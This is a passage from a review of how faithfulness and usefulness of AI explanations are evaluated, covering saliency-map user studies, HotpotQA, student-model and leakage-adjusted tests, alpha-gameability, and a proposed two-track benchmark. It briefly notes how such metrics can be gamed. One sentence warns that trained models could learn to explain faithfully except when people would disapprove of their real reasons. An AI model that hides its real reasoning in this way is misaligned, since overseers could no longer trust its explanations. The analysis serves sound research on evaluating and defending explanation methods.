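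Explanations can also change how often people accept a classifier's labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw the control maps rejected labels more often than other participants. This raised their accuracy on misclassified images, even though the maps contained no information about the classifier's mistakes.

A map may also help people see the image better without giving them any information about the model. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people photographs of happy or angry faces in which only the pixels an attribution method ranked highest, 5 to 60% of the total, were visible. People recognised the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation and least accurately with the plain gradient. When a neural network classified the same partial images, no method was consistently best.

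Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic scores do not represent what matters to people. But the participants were recognising a face, not predicting the network's output. Guided backpropagation tends to preserve outlines even when a network's weights are random, and the outline of a mouth helps people recognise a smile. An edge detector might have helped participants just as much, but the study did not include one.

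### Looking for a flaw nobody has suggested

Auditors often want to find a flaw they don't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also trained models that ignored these signals. They then compared each method's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should match the ideal map only if the model relies on the tag. These are the similarity scores:

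| Method | Bone X-rays, model uses tag | Bone X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation marked the tag most strongly both when the model used it and when the model ignored it. It would therefore raise the most false alarms, even though it looks best in a test limited to models that use the tag. On the dog photographs, the scores hardly depended on whether the model used the tag, and the plain gradient gave the tag a higher score when the model ignored it. An auditor who already suspected that a model used the tag could easily take a map that highlights it as confirmation.

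Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned only some participants about possible irrelevant signals. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), people who saw no explanations gave the flawed model a median of 4. SmoothGrad explanations lowered this to 3, with or without the warning, while the sound model's median stayed at 4.

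The maps may therefore have made people somewhat warier of the flawed model, and the difference was statistically significant among those who had received no warning. But a 3 is neutral, and an auditor who gives that rating has not found the flaw. The only group to reject the flawed model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals, but it tested this without human participants.

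### Are the weak correlations real?

The studies with people have several weaknesses that could hide a real link between faithfulness and usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared only six methods per task. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link would usually go undetected. Nguyen and colleagues used more images but collected only about two answers on average for each pairing of image and map. An image's accuracy was therefore often 0, 50 or 100%, which is a very rough measure for a correlation.

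The methods also differ in more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and simple, while gradient maps look like static, so people may do better with Grad-CAM even if the gradient map is more faithful. In many image tasks, people can recognise the object without help.

These objections weaken the claim that faithfulness and usefulness are unrelated, but they don't show that a removal score can predict usefulness. They also don't explain why maps that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

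In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by controlling faithfulness directly. They simulated an AI that sorted time series into two classes according to a pattern in one stretch of each series. The heat map covered 100, 85, 70 or 55% of that stretch and otherwise looked the same. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 series with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

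People predicted less accurately when the maps were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower correctness reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect maps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

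This evidence that faithfulness itself can help people is much better than the earlier correlations. It also suggests that small gains in faithfulness may make no practical difference. The percentages measure overlap with a known region, so they can't be converted into deletion or insertion scores. But a benchmark that ranks two methods a few per cent apart needs separate evidence that people using the maps would notice the difference.

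### Explanations written by language models

Recent studies of language models have found more consistent benefits, although most of them concern written explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with a model's answer and a follow-up question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. People predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. The test with people used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups, and explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

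The explanations consistently improved predictions for people and for language models acting as judges. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without help. Everyone saw the version without explanations first. Colin and colleagues had criticised this order because people may improve with practice.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) extends this kind of test to newer models and seven subject areas, and also finds that explanations help an observer predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the test to feature attributions put into words, so it is closer to the studies of saliency maps.

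The first of these papers treats better predictions as evidence of faithfulness, while Hong and Roth treat them as evidence of usefulness and leave open whether the explanations are faithful. Hong and Roth's reading is safer because an unfaithful explanation can also improve predictions. If the model explains that a cheetah is slower than most cars, a reader can predict its answer about the sports car even if the model didn't use that fact to reach its first answer.

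## Benchmarks that score faithfulness and usefulness separately

Someone choosing an attribution method would like a single number, and a benchmark could supply one by averaging a faithfulness score and a score from users. But an average lets a method make up for missing faithfulness with appealing maps. The numbers in this table are invented, and every score runs from 0 to 1:

| Method (invented) | Faithfulness | Users' rating | Average |
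|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

B has the higher average score, but A is more faithful, so an auditor who needs to know what the model relied on should choose A. B's developer could raise its average further just by making the maps look nicer. A harmonic mean, which ADCC uses to penalise a low score on any one part, still ranks B first, by 0.67 to 0.62.

Users' ratings can stay high even when an explanation is no longer faithful to the model. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, imagine keeping an explanation but replacing the model with one that reaches its decisions differently. The explanation would be as convincing as before, but it would no longer describe how the model reaches its decisions.

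### The HotpotQA leaderboard

Schuff and colleagues also studied the HotpotQA leaderboard, which ranks systems by a single score. Each system gets a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles. It has to answer the question and pick out the sentences that support its answer, which serve as the explanation. The ranking score, joint F1, measures how closely the answer and the sentences match those of human annotators, so it doesn't test faithfulness.

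The study used the outputs of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, such as correct answers paired with random sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers judged 25 questions from one system, so every system had five raters. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The annotators' own answers and sentences have a perfect joint F1, but seven of the ten submitted systems got better usability ratings.

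Schuff and colleagues then calculated the correlations within a 12-month window of submissions, which they moved forward through the leaderboard's history. The correlation between joint F1 and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak or negative. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, since developers had spent those years trying to raise joint F1. However, with only ten systems, each window contains just a few. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which would weaken the correlation even if no developer had exploited the metric.

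In their guidelines, they advise organisers to check automatic scores against human ratings or behaviour, and to repeat the check as new systems arrive. They also recommend regular human evaluation, including people's comments, and reporting several scores without averaging them. They use Pareto fronts to rank systems on several scores. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing those systems and repeating the process gives the second front, and so on.

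They acknowledge that a developer can reach the first front by optimising a single score. With many scores and few systems, nearly every system can end up there. On six human measures, 8 of the 15 systems shared first place, including an artificial system that gave random answers alongside the annotators' sentences.

### Student models that train with explanations

Ratings don't show whether an explanation teaches anyone how the model behaves. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, test this with a "student" model that learns to imitate the model being explained, the "teacher". One student trains on texts and the teacher's predictions for them. Another also sees an explanation of each prediction. Both students then predict the teacher's output on new texts, without explanations. If $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_S$ the student trained without explanations and $f_{S,E}$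 the one trained with them, the score is

$$\Pr\big[f_{S,E}(x)=f_T(x)\big]-\Pr\big[f_S(x)=f_T(x)\big]$$

Because the students see no explanations during the test, an explanation cannot simply leak the answer to a test question.

The teacher was a BERT film-review classifier with 93.5% accuracy, and each explanation was the top-ranked tenth of a review's tokens. Some students learned to direct their attention to these tokens, while others learned to predict which tokens the explanation contained as a second task. Pruthi and colleagues included two controls. One highlighted random tokens, and the other was a label code that highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. The table shows how often two kinds of student matched the teacher, in per cent:

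| Explanations in training | BERT student, attention, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, second task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| Plain gradient | 91.6 | 77.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention weights | 93.9 | 78.1 |

The label code badly hurt the BERT student, and Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their test resists such tricks. But the code helped the LSTM student, an older and weaker kind of network, slightly more than LIME did, and random highlights helped it too. The paper doesn't mark either control's gain as statistically significant, and with 8,000 reviews the code added only 0.6 points. Still, a weak student may benefit from almost any second task, so a method's gain should be compared with the random control's gain.

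Other results suggest that the test measures something real. Students did worse as Pruthi and colleagues replaced more of the highlights in human explanations with noise (a correlation of −0.72). The ranking of methods was also fairly stable across different students and ways of training, with an average correlation of 0.52. It agreed less well with comprehensiveness and sufficiency (0.39), both of which put LIME first. However, the test has not carried over to people. In a study of 30 crowdworkers, those who had seen random highlights did best, though the differences were not statistically significant.

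An explanation could get a perfect score by passing on all of the teacher's weights. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only highlighted words and by using students with different architectures. It is harder to stop a method from teaching the student the task instead of how the teacher works. The teacher is usually right, so highlighting words that carry sentiment should help a student imitate it, whichever words the teacher relied on. Human highlights raised one student's accuracy on human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%, although there was no model for those highlights to be faithful to. The score should therefore count as a measure of usefulness. Methods can also be trained to raise it, as in *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which optimises explanations for teaching such students.

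### Adjusting for explanations that give away the answer

In tests of written explanations, an observer often sees the explanation while predicting the model's answer, and the explanation may simply state that answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) try to correct for this. They train a language model as the observer, to predict the explained model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer correctly from it alone.

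Let $G_1$ be the group of $n_1$ examples with leaking explanations and $G_0$ the group of $n_0$ others. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the observer is right on example $i$ with both the input and the explanation, and let $a_i$ be 1 if it is right with the input alone. The adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}\sum_{i\in G_0}(b_i-a_i)+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i\in G_1}(b_i-a_i)\right)$$

The two groups count equally, whatever their sizes.

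The adjustment reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and human-written ones on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The observer was right 92.3% of the time with the model's explanations and 90.1% of the time with the human-written ones. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human-written ones scored 14.7. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, which is another reason to keep ratings out of a usefulness score.

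As a check, three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 examples. Their judgments of whether an explanation had helped had a correlation of only 0.29 with the language model's.

The formula also doesn't remove all of the leakage. Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations just state the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 90% to 100%. That group's gain is 0.10, all from leakage. If the one remaining explanation corrects a mistake, its group's gain is 1, and the final score, which averages the two groups, is an excellent 0.55. Pruthi and colleagues raised this objection and added that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks. Real data can be similarly lopsided. On one dataset, about 97% of the human explanations leaked, so the other 3% determined half of the score.

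Hase and colleagues also trained models to produce explanations that help the observer without leaking. Only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, so the score was at least hard to optimise with 2020 methods.

### Simulated users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) start from the question a user wants to answer. They generate many examples of what the user would see, including the explanation, and label each with the correct answer. They train a model, called an agent, on some of these examples and measure its accuracy on the rest.

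They compared agents with people on three tasks and ran their own studies for two of them, with 20 people per type of explanation. One task was to say whether raising a certain feature would increase a model's output. The agent saw examples from many models, so it could not succeed by memorising one. The other was to say whether a model's training data had a fault, in which average values had replaced some of the real ones. The explanations included GAMs, models built as a sum of separate curves that a person can inspect. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

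| Explanation | Raising a feature: agent | Raising a feature: people | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

LIME was clearly the best explanation for the first task and the worst for the second, so a usefulness score means little unless it is reported with the task. The agents picked out the same best explanations as people did, but were far more accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to screen explanations before a study with people, not to replace the study.

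A label code could exploit this test because the agent sees the explanation at test time. If the task is to predict a model's output, a trained agent would learn the code and be right every time. But for the question about raising a feature, the user wants an explanation that reliably gives the answer. So whether giving away the answer is a flaw depends on what the user is supposed to work out.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes a check similar to the thought experiment about replacing the model. A language model acted as the user and predicted how other models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning about one question improved the simulated user's predictions of Llama 3's answers to another by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning also improved its predictions of two other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the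 gain probably came from information about the passage, which would help predict any model's answers.

The paper applied this check to reasoning, not to attributions. Naming an attribution method's top-ranked sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but the gains did not carry over to a student-teacher test.

### A definition of a gameable score

Each of these designs blocks particular exploits. The definition of α-gameability in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, mentioned earlier, is more general and covers tests that insert a word into a language model's input. In one example, adding "greyish" before "building" changed the model's answer, but its written explanation didn't mention the word.

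Let $I$ be the effect of the inserted word on the model's answer, and let $E$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. A score is α-gameable if some model can reach α on average, given unlimited data, even though $E$ and $I$ are statistically independent. If α is the maximum score, a model can get full marks with no link between its explanations and its behaviour.

The test that the paper proves to be 1-gameable is called the Counterfactual Test, and the theorem holds for any dataset. The score is the share of answer-changing insertions ($I=1$) that the explanation mentions:

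$$\mathbb{E}[E\mid I=1]$$

The proof uses a model that answers at random and repeats its whole input as the explanation, so $E$ is always 1. A constant is independent of $I$, so the score is 1.

Scoring the correlation between $E$ and $I$ avoids this, because independent quantities have a correlation of 0. But the correlation depends heavily on the share of insertions that change the answer. Suppose an explanation mentions 80% of the words that change the answer and 10% of the others. The correlation is 0.70 if half of all insertions change the answer, but only 0.26 if 1.4% do, the rate for one model and dataset in the paper. The paper also proposes a score based on the two percentages, which does not depend on that share. An uninformative explanation gets 0.5, the lowest possible score.

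The definition also applies to attribution benchmarks when the tester knows which features matter. $E$ is then a feature's attribution, and $I$ is its known effect. Zhou and colleagues' image test is at least 0.4-gameable, because a random map scores 40%. Average Drop is close to fully gameable, because Fake-CAM's fixed map gets a nearly perfect score.

The definition works less well for removal tests, which measure a feature's effect by deleting it. By that measure, $E$ and $I$ are strongly linked for Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, so the definition does not flag a problem. Inserting a word is less disruptive than deleting one, and the paper kept only the most natural-sounding 5% of the altered texts.

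Independence is also a very weak requirement. The program that marks every coloured patch in AttributionLab's images meets it without consulting the network. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* warns that models trained on its ungameable scores could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the only words the tests insert. Worse, they could learn to give faithful explanations except when people would disapprove of their real reasons.

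### A protocol with two tracks

The protocol below scores faithfulness and usefulness separately. Most of its parts come from published studies, but the combination, the rule for excluding methods, the rotation of planted signals and the use of swapped explanations with people are new suggestions.

The organisers would train the models for the faithfulness track, so that no entrant could add a wrapper. Each pair of models would take the same kinds of input but rely on different planted signals, which the organisers would change every round. They would also use a hidden evaluator model to check for explanations that encode the prediction in their choice of features, and would penalise those explanations. The evaluator need not achieve strong detection, but its training data should also be secret, because Hsia and colleagues fooled EVAL-X using copies trained on the same data.

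Keeping test data private offers only limited protection. HotpotQA does this, and its score still seems to have drifted away from human ratings. The organisers would therefore need to repeat the comparison with people that Schuff and colleagues recommend.

The usefulness track would specify one task, such as predicting which X-rays a classifier will get wrong. Simulated users would screen the methods, and people would then test the best few. Participants would study explanations, then make predictions without them. One group would see explanations of a different model that usually gives the same answers as the classifier. Any benefit this group also gets probably comes from learning about the X-rays rather than the classifier.

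The organisers would publish the settings for both tracks, including the main score, before entries open. Sarpong and Commey's checklist could record many of these choices, although they designed it for reporting a finished study. If several settings are acceptable, the organisers should report the results for each setting separately rather than as an average rank, which can change when another method enters.

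Control explanations would compete in both tracks. They would include a random ranking, a random block, an edge detector and a label code. A method that fails to beat every control in a track would get no rank there. Each part has a cost, and researchers have already tried some of them:

| Part | Main cost | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Control explanations | Extra participants for every control in the usefulness track | Yes, but usually only one or two at a time |
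| Settings fixed in advance | A poor choice lasts for a whole round | Partly: ERASER fixes the shares of words to remove |
| Hidden evaluator | Organisers must run entrants' code, and outsiders cannot check the scores | Partly: HotpotQA hides its test data |
| Planted answers | Many models to train (100 in Zhou and colleagues' image test), and only for signals that someone thought to plant | Yes, without rotation |
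| Named task with people | Recruiting people for each method and task (1,150 in Colin and colleagues' study) | Yes, usually without a planted-answer test of the same methods |

The results would appear in two columns with no average. If readers need a single list, it could rank methods by Pareto front, using only these two scores and including only methods that beat the controls in both tracks. Methods like A and B in the invented table could then share first place, and a hospital worried about timestamps would choose the more faithful one.
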